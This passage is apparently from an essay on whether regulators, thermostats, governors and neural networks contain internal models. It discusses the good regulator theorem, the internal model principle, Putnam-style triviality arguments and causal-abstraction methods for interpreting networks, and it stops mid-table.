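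Rayhawk's side should conclude that the two controllers' equivalence means they make the same distinctions, not that they have the same parts. The implicit model is also not unique. Rayhawk pointed out that one linear controller can be optimal for several problems, and that nobody can infer its assumptions about disturbances without first assuming something about its targets and costs. In the example, the factor of one half fixes the ratio between the two variances, but the same controller would be optimal in a calm climate and a stormy one with that ratio.

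### Must a good regulator be a model?

The best-known attempt to prove that controllers need models is by Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*. They use three variables: the state S of a system, the action R of a regulator, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They define a good regulator as one that minimizes the entropy of Z (its unpredictability, in bits).

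Suppose that in some state of the system, the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and these lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by always taking the action whose outcome is already more common overall. So in the best regulators, all the actions taken in a given state lead to the same outcome. One action per state is then enough, and if the regulator has no unnecessary randomness, its action is a function of the system's state, S. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

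The title claims much more than this. If either of two identical heaters will warm a cold room, a regulator that chooses between them by tossing a coin does as well as any other, but its action is not a function of the weather. The result therefore covers only regulators that are both successful and as simple as possible. The abstract mentions simplicity, but the title does not. The proof also gives the regulator direct access to the state of the system, so simply copying S would count as modelling it.

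The abstract's word "isomorphic" is also too strong, because the function can send many states to one action. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's location because a constant is a function of anything, but nobody would call it a model of that location. Low entropy also isn't the same as success, since, as one critic of the theorem pointed out, a regulator that reliably leaves the streets full of rubbish has a very predictable outcome. The theorem is much too weak to support Conant and Ashby's corollary that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be successful and efficient.

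In 2021 John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, published a repair that adds a delay and a limited memory. The regulator receives evidence, selects what to store, and later receives its task. For example, a harbourmaster looks at the sky in the morning and decides in the afternoon whether a boat may sail. A small boat may sail if the chance of a storm is below 50%, and a large one if it is below 70%.

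| Morning sky | Chance of a storm | Small boat | Large boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80% | stays | stays |
| Grey | 80% | stays | stays |
| Hazy | 60% | stays | sails |
| Clear | 10% | sails | sails |

If only small boats ask, the harbourmaster needs just two memory states, one for a clear sky and one for any other sky. If large boats ask too, the harbourmaster needs a separate state for a hazy sky. No boat's limit would require distinguishing a red sky from a grey one. Wentworth proves this more generally. Suppose that whenever two pieces of evidence support different probabilities, some possible task calls for different actions. Then the smallest memory that allows the best possible decisions has exactly one state for each set of probabilities that the evidence can support.

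The reasoning is close to that of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, with the later tasks in the role of continuations, and it explains well why a thermostat works without a model. A thermostat always has the same task, and its current reading is enough. An animal, like the harbourmaster, may use what it saw this morning for any of several later tasks, such as finding food, avoiding a predator or getting home.

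The repaired theorem still shows more about which situations a regulator must distinguish than about what its memory states represent. A reader of Wentworth's post observed that the memory alone does not determine the probabilities. The harbourmaster's three states would work equally well in a port where the chances were 20%, 55% and 90%. Learning more about the probabilities requires looking at how the regulator uses its memory, and even then two boats' limits only place each probability within a range.

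### The internal model principle

Control engineers usually rely on a more exact result from the 1970s, the *internal model principle*, which the air conditioner illustrates. Suppose its controller has no memory and outputs u = −e. With the steady draught of −4, the machine has to add 4° a minute to hold any steady temperature. This controller does so only when the reading is −4, so the room settles 4° below the target. The proportional-integral controller gets the room to the target. The reading is then 0 and carries no information about the draught, so the 4° a minute has to come from inside the controller, from its running sum.

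If the draught instead adds a degree one minute and takes one away the next, a running sum is no longer enough. A perfect controller would read 0 every minute and still have to alternate its output, so it needs at least two internal states that swap in time with the draught. In general, a controller in a linear system can perfectly cancel a kind of disturbance only if it contains a copy of the process that generates it. Ruffini notes that no equally general result exists for nonlinear systems.

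In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine an abstract version of the principle that does not require linearity. It divides the world into an environment that runs by itself, a plant (the thing under control) and a controller. The first assumption is that the controller eventually brings the system into its target states and keeps it there. The second is that, while the system is in those states, the controller runs without influence from the plant. The third is that each state of the environment then goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Together, these assumptions imply that the controller's states change in step with the environment's, although several environment states may share one controller state. Baltieri and colleagues call the third assumption hard to motivate and point out that many controllers violate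 the second. For example, a controller that has to keep a noisy quantity within a margin must keep reacting to the noise.

The thermostat is outside the principle for the same reason. It works by letting the room drift between two limits, so it can never ignore its sensor. Kennaway's view is therefore consistent with that of the control theorists. A controller can do without a model if its users tolerate some error, as they do when a room is comfortable enough at 20.5°, or if its sensor keeps supplying the information it needs.

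### Springs, rocks and putters

Thobani mainly objects that the principle defines "model" too loosely. The version Thobani examines has two requirements: the controller's present state must determine its next one, and different environment states must go with different controller states. A bicycle's suspension spring can meet both. The environment is the height of the ground under the front wheel, and the frame counts as well regulated when the ground is level. Each height compresses the spring to a different length. If the ground flattens out according to a fixed rule, the spring's length follows a fixed rule too. But the spring doesn't use its length to predict the ground. It also can't run *offline*: with no ground pushing on it, its behavior gives no information about how the ground will change.

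One could amend the definition so that the environment must not act on the controller during perfect regulation. Thobani's counterexample is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, a low one drags it to the seabed, and the rock never moves again. The rock also contains a natural clock, such as a radioactive process. We can then put "on the beach at an even tick" and "on the seabed at an odd tick" in one group, which we pair with high waves, and pair all other states with low waves. Under this grouping, the rock's state matches the waves forever without further contact. Philosophers have used similar rock examples to argue against theories of computation. Thobani concludes that a real model must supply predictions that an agent can use to succeed at something, and nobody could use the rock without a way to pick out the groups.

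The minimality test reduces each of Thobani's three examples to one state. Nothing uses the rock's output, so all its states merge. An ideal spring's push depends only on the current force on it, so it also has a one-state equivalent, and the putter never changes. But the running sum passes the test. It also does well by Thobani's standards, because the controller in effect uses it to forecast the next minute's draught, and it can work offline. If the sensor sticks at 0 once the room has reached its target, the controller keeps adding 4° a minute, which is correct for as long as the draught lasts. Calling the sum a model is reasonable, though it may be a very small one, of a single quantity that stays the same.

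### The doorstop

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, explicitly use a loose notion of model. They prove that every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment, but the interpretation depends on an observer as much as on the regulator.

The observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of regulator state and environment state that count as success. The system regulates if the good set contains a non-empty *regulating set*, which the system never leaves once it is inside. When the regulator is in state x, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in the regulating set.

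Take a thermostat that switches on at 19° and off at 22°, in a room that warms or cools by 1° per step. The sensor reports only "low" (19° or less), "high" (22° or more) or "between". The good set is every combination with a temperature from 19° to 22°. The system then goes round a cycle:

| Thermostat | Temperatures in the regulating set | Belief attributed to the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19°, 20°, 21° | the room is at 19°, 20° or 21° |
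| Off | 20°, 21°, 22° | the room is at 20°, 21° or 22° |

If the thermostat is on and the next report is "between", a perfect reasoner who started with the first belief could conclude the room is now at 20° or 21°. The thermostat stays on, so its attributed belief still includes 19°. Virgo and colleagues allow this, because a reasoner may forget information but may not rule out anything that is still possible. If the report is "high", the reasoner concludes the room is at 22°, which the thermostat's new belief includes. By the theorem, every good regulator has such an interpretation, and conversely, a regulator is good if its attributed beliefs update consistently and always satisfy its attributed goals.

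A doorstop is also a good regulator. It has one state and no sensors, and its only task is to stay in place. The observer can attribute to it a belief about the door, possibly an elaborate one, but the belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue and guide the next question. The thermostat is much nearer to the doorstop. Attributing beliefs this way handles apparent counterexamples well, but it makes "has a model" true of so many things that the useful question becomes how far the attributed beliefs depend on the regulator's state.

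Minimality helps with that question, as the turnstile shows. Let success mean that the lamp is lit exactly when the count is odd. One regulating set pairs each counter state with the counts that leave that remainder modulo 4, so the turnstile in state 2 "believes" that the count is 2, 6, 10 and so on. A larger regulating set pairs states 0 and 2 with all even counts and states 1 and 3 with all odd ones, so the turnstile has beliefs only about whether the count is odd or even. Both interpretations are valid under the theorem. Virgo and colleagues note that an observer can always choose the largest regulating set, and here that choice gives the same answer as merging the surplus states. An observer who prefers the smaller set makes no mathematical error, but attributes a difference in belief that never affects the lamp.

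### When the inside matches the outside

*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* gives conditions under which a robot's internal system has the same structure as its environment, which is a stronger requirement than having a consistent interpretation. The robot starts with no information about what its sensor readings mean. Its internal system is *surpriseless* if two sequences of actions that lead to the same internal state never lead to different sensor readings. The robot can in principle check this without seeing the environment directly.

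The paper proves that, if the robot and its environment can always get back to any combined state, being surpriseless is equivalent to *bisimulation* with the environment. This means that internal states can be paired with external states so that paired states correspond to the same reading and any action leads from paired states to paired states. Bisimulation is weaker than *isomorphism*, which requires a one-to-one match. To get isomorphism, both systems have to be minimal.

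A robot can only step clockwise around four places in a ring. If a bell rings at just one place, the robot needs four internal states to predict it, and its smallest internal system is a copy of the ring. If bells ring at two opposite places, the robot hears one on every second step and needs only two internal states. Its smallest internal system then matches the ring with opposite places merged, and the environment corresponds to the four-state counter in the turnstile example. The smallest internal system is therefore a faithful copy of the environment only if the robot's observations are enough to distinguish all of the environment's states, and the robot cannot check whether they are.

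The paper gives a simple sufficient condition for an internal map of the environment, which is that one place has a unique sensor reading and no single action leads to the same place from two other places. The sensor can also point inwards. If the environment's states are positions of the robot's body, a signal that identifies one posture can be enough for an internal map of all of them.

The authors are sympathetic to enactivism and don't conclude that such a map is a representation. They stress that a matching structure can appear in a system whose only objective is to avoid surprise. Thobani's requirement of use complements this point. There is a much better case for saying that a robot has a model if it uses its copy of the ring to choose where to go than if the copy is a by-product.

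### The steam engine's governor

Philosophers have debated the same issue about an older machine, James Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, which partly closes the steam valve. As the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens.

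In a 1995 article, Tim van Gelder compared the centrifugal governor with an imaginary computing governor, which measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target, calculates how the steam pressure should change, calculates how far to turn the valve, turns it and starts again. The computing governor manipulates representations in a fixed order. Van Gelder argued that the centrifugal governor has none, and that cognition may be more like the centrifugal governor. The angle of the arms is the obvious candidate for a representation, since it varies with engine speed. Van Gelder replied that mere correlation is not representation, that we can explain the governor completely without calling the angle a representation, and that the angle and the speed correspond only when the speed is constant. Each continuously affects the other, and "stands for" seems too crude a description of that relationship.

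For example, if light arms of length l are hinged at the spindle and turn steadily at ω radians per second, their angle θ from the vertical satisfies cos θ = g/(ω²l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms half a metre long settle at about 38° at 5 radians per second and 57° at 6. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 5 to 6, the arms are still at 38° for a moment. At any speed below about 4.4 radians per second, they hang straight down.

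William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the flywheel's speed, as is plain from why the arms are there. The valve cannot respond directly to the speed, so the arms put information about it into a form that can move the valve, and the valve uses that information. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), whose author had written very favourably about van Gelder's argument, reports that Bechtel's reply may have changed their mind about part of it.

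Bechtel has the stronger argument, because it rests on how the arms' angle is used as well as on its correlation with speed. The arms' delay also counts for representation rather than against it. When the spindle is turning at 6 and the arms are still at the angle for 5, the valve lets in too much steam, and raising the arms to 57° by hand would correct this. By Harding's test, the angle is then misrepresenting the speed. Van Gelder's strongest remaining point is that an engineer can write down the equations for the arms, the valve and the engine without mentioning representation. But an engineer could also describe the computing governor without mentioning representation, by writing down the equations for its circuits.

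Neither of them discussed what a minimality test would imply. If the angle matched the speed at every instant, the present speed would be enough to set the valve, and the smallest equivalent governor would need no internal state. Because the arms have inertia, the valve's position also depends on past speeds, so a minimal equivalent must keep track of two quantities, such as the angle and how fast it is changing. The mismatch that van Gelder cited against representation is therefore the reason the arms' state passes the test. A computing governor that moved the valve identically would have the same minimal equivalent, and its separate figures for the speed error and the pressure change would be eliminated, like the air conditioner's simulated room. Anyone who thinks that only one of these governors represents speed must therefore appeal to how they work inside.

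None of this makes the governor a model of the engine in Kennaway's sense. The arms supply one usable quantity, but they drop when the engine stops and cannot be used to predict what it will do next.

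## Which translations from physical states to a description are allowed

Partition refinement starts from a table of states, inputs and outputs, but a physical machine doesn't come with one. The turnstile's wheel turns smoothly, so somebody has to decide which angles count as state 2, which jolts count as pulses, and how bright the lamp must be to count as lit. These decisions make up a *translation*, a rule that pairs the physical states of a system with the states of an abstract description. The minimality test can't begin without a translation, because an investigator has to identify states before merging them.

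Some of the freedom in choosing a translation is harmless. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, describes a gate whose output is 5 volts only when both of its inputs are 5 volts. If 5 volts stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If 0 volts stands for "true", it computes "or", because 0 volts on either input gives 0 volts on the output. The paper concludes that what a system computes always depends on an observer's mapping. But both descriptions draw the same line between the two voltages, and the components that receive the output respond to voltages regardless of their labels. Partition refinement gives the same groups either way. The serious problem is translations that can group any physical states together.

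### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In 1988 Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary object goes through the states of every finite automaton. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching the rock, so it is never in the same total condition twice. Call the range of conditions it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. Let A mean "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and let B mean "s₂, s₄ or s₆". Under this translation, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, which is what the two-state turnstile does if one person passes every minute. Under other groupings, the rock would go through the states of any other automaton that runs without input.

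In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so on the textbook definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. Searle thought a tighter definition could probably block this result, for example by requiring causal relations between the program's states. His deeper objection was that nothing in physics makes a state a symbol. A voltage is a 1 only because someone treats it as a 1, whereas a heart pumps blood regardless of what anyone thinks about it.

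If such translations are allowed, the rock has as good a claim as the turnstile to two functional states.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers agrees that the rock goes through the sequence but denies that it implements the machine. An automaton's table gives the next state for every state, however the machine got there. The rock went from A to B at 12:01, but in slightly different weather it might have gone into a condition in neither group. An automaton can also have states that a particular run never visits, and Putnam's construction assigns no physical states to them. The construction reproduces only a single run of the machine, which Chalmers calls a *trace*.

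The minimality proposal already includes this requirement, because its test covers every *possible* later output. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) replies to Chalmers by defending a weaker result, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing its program. This may be enough for Bishop's argument about minds, but it doesn't help sort functional differences from surplus ones, because a single trace doesn't show what would have followed from any other state.

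Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument but rejects it again. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays wherever it is put. A radioactive process could be the clock, and a scratch on the surface could be the dial. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial's other settings supply physical states for the automaton states that the run never visits. Every such rock therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers takes this to show that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind, because they can only follow a fixed path that ends in a loop.

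Once the description includes inputs, the rock no longer implements it, because the rock doesn't respond to people passing. But a system that keeps a record of its inputs can still qualify too easily. Suppose the two-state turnstile is attached to the paper tape that gets one hole per person. We can count 0, 4 or 8 holes as state 0, count 1, 5 or 9 holes as state 1, and so on. However many holes there are, a pulse adds one, and the lamp is lit whenever the number is odd. Under this translation, the two-state turnstile implements the four-state counter, although nothing reads the tape. In Chalmers's own example, a device that always outputs 0, with a dial and a record of its inputs, implements a program that tests numbers for primality and then outputs 0 regardless of the result.

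The minimality test handles this loophole well. It reduces the four-state counter to two states and the primality program to one, so the structure that the tape seemed to add was surplus. But Chalmers sees a danger in this kind of reduction. If a system's cognitive properties depend only on the simplest automaton that is enough for its behaviour, and everything else is "irrelevant implementational detail", then any two systems that behave alike would have the same cognitive properties, because their automata reduce to the same minimal one. This would turn a theory about internal organisation into behaviourism. Chalmers avoids this by no longer describing minds with automata whose states have no parts.

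### Separate components

In a *combinatorial state automaton*, each state is a list of values, and each value has its own rule for changing. The turnstile's counter can be described this way with two digits: the last digit flips at every pulse, and the first flips when the last digit was 1. Chalmers requires each digit to occupy its own region of the physical system, and every combination of digits to lead to the right next combination. Two electronic switches meet this requirement, but a four-position wheel does not, because both digits would have to be read off the same wheel. The choice between wheel and switches was an implementation detail while only the lamp mattered, but for Chalmers it affects which computation the machine implements.

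The requirement of separate regions is slightly too strict, as Chalmers acknowledges. A computer with virtual memory moves a value from one physical location to another as space becomes free, yet the value is still a single component of the program. The requirement also admits some systems it should exclude. For example, a system could have three parts, each of which copies the full contents of all three at every step. Each part would then have enough information for a translation to assign it whatever value the automaton requires. The contents would triple at every step, making them about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps, and Chalmers is satisfied that no such system will ever exist.

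Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* gives a much more practical example of a false implementation. Weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grams can be put in separate places on a scale, with each weight standing for a binary digit that is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is absent. The pointer shows the total. If we translate the positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 as "prime" and the rest as "not prime", the scale tests four-digit binary numbers for primality, but all the sorting happens in the translation. An engineer could make the machine really test for primes by adding a lamp that lit only at those six positions, but would have to build the sorting into the machine.

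To exclude such cases, Mallah proposes that the physical state behind a value must carry no more information about the earlier values that produced it than the value itself does. A pointer at 7 reveals exactly which weights are on the scale, but "prime" does not, so the scale fails. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude a good circuit whose output voltage varied very slightly with its inputs, so Mallah allows a range of pointer positions to count as one physical value. The scale still fails, because its prime positions are scattered among the others.

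Another way to keep the rock from counting as an implementation is to fix the meaning of the states in advance. Rescorla argues in *A Theory of Computational Implementation* that a system implements a model only if the model accurately describes it. A model of a lift might have states such as "the door is closed and the lift is on the first floor", so only something with a door, two floors to visit and the right buttons can implement it. This is a sensible account of engineering, where people write the model and its meaning together. But someone who applies a minimality test to a brain is trying to discover what its states are, and has no list of meanings to start from.

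Under each of these restrictions, a system can still have more than one description. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, asks whether any theory of implementation can avoid implying that one system implements several automata at once. Chalmers doesn't consider this a problem, since every system implements a trivial one-state automaton, and a computer can run two programs. An observer may choose which description to use, but whether a description is true of the system doesn't depend on the observer. That seems a good answer to Searle, provided there is some limit on the translations.

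### Intervening and translating

*Causal abstraction* is a newer theory, which researchers use mainly on neural networks. It makes the translation an explicit part of any claim about what a system computes. Geiger and colleagues base their account of implementation on it, in these steps:

1. Describe the physical system as a list of variables, with a rule for each variable that gives its value from the values of others. Describe the proposed computation in the same way.
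2. Running a model means working out all the values from the inputs onwards. The simplest intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and runs the model again.
3. A translation τ pairs each state of the system with a state of the computation, and a second rule ω pairs interventions on the system with interventions on the computation.
4. Check that for every intervention *i* that ω covers, τ(Run(system after *i*)) = Run(computation after ω(*i*)).

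Intervening on the system and then translating the result has to give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the computation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone doesn't specify where in the system each variable of the computation is. A stricter relation, *constructive abstraction*, gives each of those variables its own block of physical variables, with no overlap between blocks. These blocks serve roughly the same purpose as Chalmers's separate regions, but they aren't defined spatially.

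Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain matching objects or neither does. One way to do it is with a circuit of XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise:

B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)
C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

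They also build a small neural network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. For inputs of 0 or 1, the first two hidden units are max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), so both are 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. The other two units do the same for the second pair. Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the other two. The second hidden layer combines p and q so that the output is

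y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

This is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches, and 0 otherwise. The translation sets B₁ to 1 when the first two hidden units are equal, sets B₂ to 1 when the other two are equal, and sets C to 1 when y is 0. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer, so that layer is an implementation detail relative to this description.

An *interchange intervention* gives a variable the value it would have had for a different input. Here is one on B₁ and its block of units:

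| | First two hidden units | Output y | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same inputs, with the block's values from inputs 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network's output changes exactly as the circuit's does, and the same is true for every other pair of inputs. The two can differ, though, when an experimenter forces values on the units. If the first two units are both set to 1, they are equal, which should mean a match, but with a matching second pair y is 0.02, which is the wrong answer. No input produces that state, so the translation has to leave it out.

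### A circuit that matches only after recarving

Geiger and colleagues compare the XNOR circuit with another that gives the same answers:

D₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
D₂ = the final answer, worked out directly from all four inputs
C = D₂

In the second circuit, D₁ affects nothing, and no block of variables corresponds to B₂ because no part of the circuit shows whether the second pair matches. But we can define new variables, B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂). The new B₂ always has the right value. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "alike", the second pair must match too. We can also reverse the redescription, because D₂ = XNOR(B₁, B₂). Described in the new variables, the second circuit is the same as the first.

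An experimenter can set B₁ to 0 in the original circuit by fixing one value, but in the second circuit has to fix D₁ at 0 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that outputs 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. This "intervention" adds a part that the second circuit didn't have, one that compares only those two inputs. The redescription also treats D₁, which doesn't affect the output, as B₁, which does.

Geiger and colleagues still accept that the second circuit implements the first in a minimal sense, since the translation gives perfect control over the answer. They think the common intuition that it doesn't concerns what makes a good explanation rather than implementation. But it seems odd to credit a circuit with a comparison that an experimenter has to add to it.

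Researchers can't forbid this kind of recarving, because trained networks rarely assign one variable to one set of units. In earlier work by Geiger and others, a network that had learned the pairs task had no separate blocks of units for B₁ and B₂, but the two variables appeared after a rotation of the axes of a hidden layer. The rotation changes the layer's coordinates, just as the change from x₁ and x₂ to p and q did for the linear system with two variables. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, gradually adjusts the rotation until interchange interventions on the network have the effects that the circuit predicts. The usual score is *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the percentage of test interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

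### Any network, any algorithm

Suppose a network's hidden layer records which of the 16 possible inputs in the pairs task arrived, and the next layer looks up the answer. We can describe each hidden state by four facts: B₁, B₂, A₁ and A₃. These determine the whole input, since A₂ equals A₁ when B₁ is 1 and differs from it when B₁ is 0. For example, the input 1011 has B₁ = 0. If we change B₁ to 1 and keep the other three facts fixed, the description now matches the hidden state for 1111, and the network looks up "alike", as the XNOR circuit would. Changing B₁ or B₂ gives the same answer as the XNOR circuit for every input. Under this translation, the network therefore implements the XNOR circuit, even though it never compares any of its inputs.

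*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation may be any reversible function of each layer's values, then, given five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task.

| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an infinite one, as strings of text do | The translation can handle hidden states one by one |
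| Different inputs give different hidden states in every layer | The translation can recover the input from the hidden state |
| In every layer, each output has some hidden state that leads to it | After an intervention, the translation can choose a state that gives the output the algorithm requires |
| The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each | Each variable gets its own place, and the spare unit carries the rest of the information |
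| The network solves the task | Network and algorithm agree when nobody intervenes |

These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Most are transformers, and Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different hidden states for different inputs, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. The theorem resembles Putnam's claim that, for automata with inputs, anything with the right behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. It is stronger in one respect, because it covers algorithms with separate variables and requires the right response to interventions.

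A proof that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. On the pairs task, they compared rotations with more powerful non-linear translations. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear translations, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer of the trained network and over 80% even in networks with random weights.

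They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text ends "Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a non-linear translation, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. These models are untrained and can't do the task, so the experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can. The models supplied a distinct hidden state for each sentence and a range of possible outputs, and the translation learned everything else needed to match the algorithm.

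The translations had limits. One algorithm for the pairs task starts by copying the first object, and its accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the translation being too small, because the hidden layers did seem to contain the object's identity. Accuracy on the language task was also low when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in the training sentences.

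### Allowing only linear translations

Most researchers who use causal abstraction allow only rotations or other linear translations. One reason to do so is that each unit in a network adds up weighted signals from the layer below, so a later layer can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. The restriction also leads to the intuitive verdict on the second circuit, because XNOR(D₁, D₂) is not a weighted sum of D₁ and D₂. In the largest Pythia model they tested, Sutter and colleagues found that linear translations became nearly perfect only as the model learned the task. They are inclined to take this as support for linear encoding but say they can't justify the inference formally.

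A rule that allows only linear translations would exclude some real codes. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol in the direction of an activity pattern and its position in the pattern's size. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) calls such codes "onions" and mentions others arranged in circles. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as evidence against linear encoding. Geiger and colleagues count it as a linear code with more than one dimension, and knew of no truly non-linear variable in a large pretrained language model. Whether the rule makes sense also depends on the kind of system. Weighted sums have no special role in a toothed wheel or a steam governor, and neuroscientists disagree about whether the rule is too strict or too loose for brains.

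Even when only rotations are allowed, a feature the model never uses can appear to control its output, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The paper imagines adding one neuron to a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". The neuron records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, and it has no outgoing connections. Suppose its value g is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", while elsewhere in the layer n is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Rotating the axes by 45° gives, up to a scale factor, u = g + n and v = g − n. "The man" then has u = −4 and v = −2, and "the woman" has u = 2 and v = 4. If we give "the man" the woman's u, then n = (u − v)/2 = (2 + 2)/2 = 2, and the model continues with "are". Gender appears to control the verb, even though nothing in the model uses the gender neuron. The paper also reports such "parasite features"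 in real pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear translations only slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Charging for complexity

In the scale, the lookup network and the random language models, the translation performs the computation credited to the system. So it is reasonable to accept a complex translation only when no simpler one works, and even then to count its complexity against the claim. The complexity required can also be informative. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer translation was nearly perfect at every stage of training, but translations with one or two layers became perfect only later. By then, the model contained something about the task that the translation had previously had to supply.

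It is hard to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument about *probes*, small networks trained to read information out of larger ones, and according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled it. Researchers tried measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and choosing the probe with the shortest description. The relative weight of accuracy and complexity has no obvious value, like the weight β in the information bottleneck, and a measure of complexity depends on the language of description.

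A fixed limit would also exclude systems whose own decoding is complex. If a computer encrypts its memory, the translation from voltages to numbers is very complicated, yet the computer uses those numbers in every calculation. A fairer measure of complexity would leave out any decoding that the system itself performs at a later stage. It would ignore the computer's decryption but still count all the sorting of primes needed to interpret the scale. Applying this measure requires knowing a good deal about how the system works, which is what the investigator was trying to find out.

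### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues put most weight on prediction, because we usually want to explain more than the responses we have already recorded. Suppose a child has learned the pairs task with shapes and faces, and we think the child uses the XNOR circuit. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the same circuit should work for a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. A translation made to fit the old cases gives no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues' translations, for example, failed on unfamiliar names. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which linear translations helped predict how models would handle variants of a task.

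This is the most principled reply, because it applies the ordinary scientific standard against overfitting and doesn't assume any particular kind of code. It also deals with the gender neuron. If gender controlled the verb, the unaltered model would write "the woman are", and it doesn't. A test based only on interventions wouldn't detect this, because the rotated-axes trick works for new nouns as well as old ones.

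Testing a translation on new inputs requires deciding which kinds of novelty matter, since Sutter and colleagues' translations did well on unseen sentences and failed only on unseen names. Requiring a translation to work on new inputs could also exclude genuine but narrow representations. A child who confuses up with down will fail with arrows, even if the child's procedure for comparing pairs is intact. The turnstile receives only pulses, so it can't be tested on a new kind of input, although few people would doubt that its last digit tracks odd and even.

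### Where minimality helps

Minimality limits the size of the description but not the complexity of the translation. The scale's description has two states, "prime" and "not prime", which cannot be merged under any test. The rock's description, with states A and B, is as small as the turnstile's two-state description.

If only the final answer counts, minimality even favours complicated translations. The pairs task has 16 possible inputs, which fall into two groups, "alike" and "not alike". The smallest description of the input layer therefore has two states, and the translation has to do the whole task to determine which one the system is in. This description omits the genuine B₁ and B₂ as well as the spurious ones.

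The test is more useful when applied to the system's own variables, before translation. In the second circuit, D₁ affects nothing, so an investigator can delete it. That leaves one binary variable between the inputs and the output, and no reversible redescription can turn it into the two that the XNOR circuit needs. The rotation likewise depends on the inert gender neuron, so deleting that neuron rules it out. Without the paper tape, the two-state turnstile also fails the second assumption of the theorem. It is in the same state after two people as after four, while the four-state counter is in state 2 after two people and state 0 after four, so no translation can map the turnstile's states to the counter's.

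Trained networks are much harder to simplify in this way. Their hidden states seem to keep almost all the information about the input, and few directions in them are exactly inert, so deleting only what makes no difference would remove very little. An investigator who deletes more has to choose how much difference to tolerate and whether to delete single units, groups of units or directions.

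## From states to parts: removal tests, redundancy and distributed coding

Removing a unit from a network and merging two of its states both look like ways to delete what makes no difference, but they can give opposite verdicts on the same machine. The turnstile's four-state counter can run on two wires, each at 0 or 1, and an engineer can match the wires to the states in more than one way:

| State | Ordinary binary (high wire, low wire) | Gray code (high wire, low wire) | Lamp |
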